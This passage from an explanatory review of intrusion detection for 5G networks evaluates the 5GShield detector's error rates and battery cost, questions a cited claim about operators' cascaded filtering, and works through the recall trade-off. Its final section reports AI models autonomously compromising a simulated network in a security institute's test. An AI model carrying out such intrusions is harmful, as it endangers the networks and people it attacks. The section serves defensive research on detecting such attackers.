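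Wu and colleagues recorded harmless messages on the commercial networks of four carriers and combined them with 26 known attacks and 869 variations. On these data, 5GShield missed about 3 per cent of attacks and had a false-positive rate of 0.029 per cent. In a two-week test on several operators' networks, the false-positive rate was 0.037 per cent. The researchers report that 5GShield also identified two attack attempts in the wild. These detections are valuable evidence, but two cases are too few to estimate recall, since nobody knows how many attacks it missed. An edge server would also have different data and face different attacks.

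Power use could also be an obstacle. The team calls 5GShield lightweight but reports that it uses an extra 428 milliampere-hours (mAh) of battery charge per hour, which alone would drain a 5,000 mAh phone battery in less than 12 hours.

### Do operators use simple filters first?

Hussain and colleagues claim that operators screen traffic with simple methods before running deep models. Their source is a 2018 paper by Shone and colleagues, which proposes a detection method and does not survey operators. The review also cites general surveys of edge computing for a similar design, but these are weak evidence of what security teams do.

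The arrangement saves processing time. Suppose a decision tree takes 0.01 milliseconds per record, a deep network takes 2, and the tree flags 1 per cent of records. The average time per record is then 0.01 + 0.01 × 2 = 0.03 milliseconds, compared with 2 for running the deep network on everything. But the deep network never receives the attacks that the tree misses. If the tree catches 90 per cent of attacks and the network confirms 95 per cent of those, overall recall is 85.5 per cent. Interviews with operators' security staff would better show how common this design is and whether they accept the lower recall.

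### AI-driven attackers in 2026

Attackers may now be able to use AI to carry out entire intrusions. The UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that AI models had compromised its hardest simulated network without human help. The conditions favoured the models, and no defenders were active, so the test does not show whether a detector would have noticed the intrusion. Researchers could repeat the runs with a learned detector monitoring the traffic, and could also use the recorded traffic as test data.
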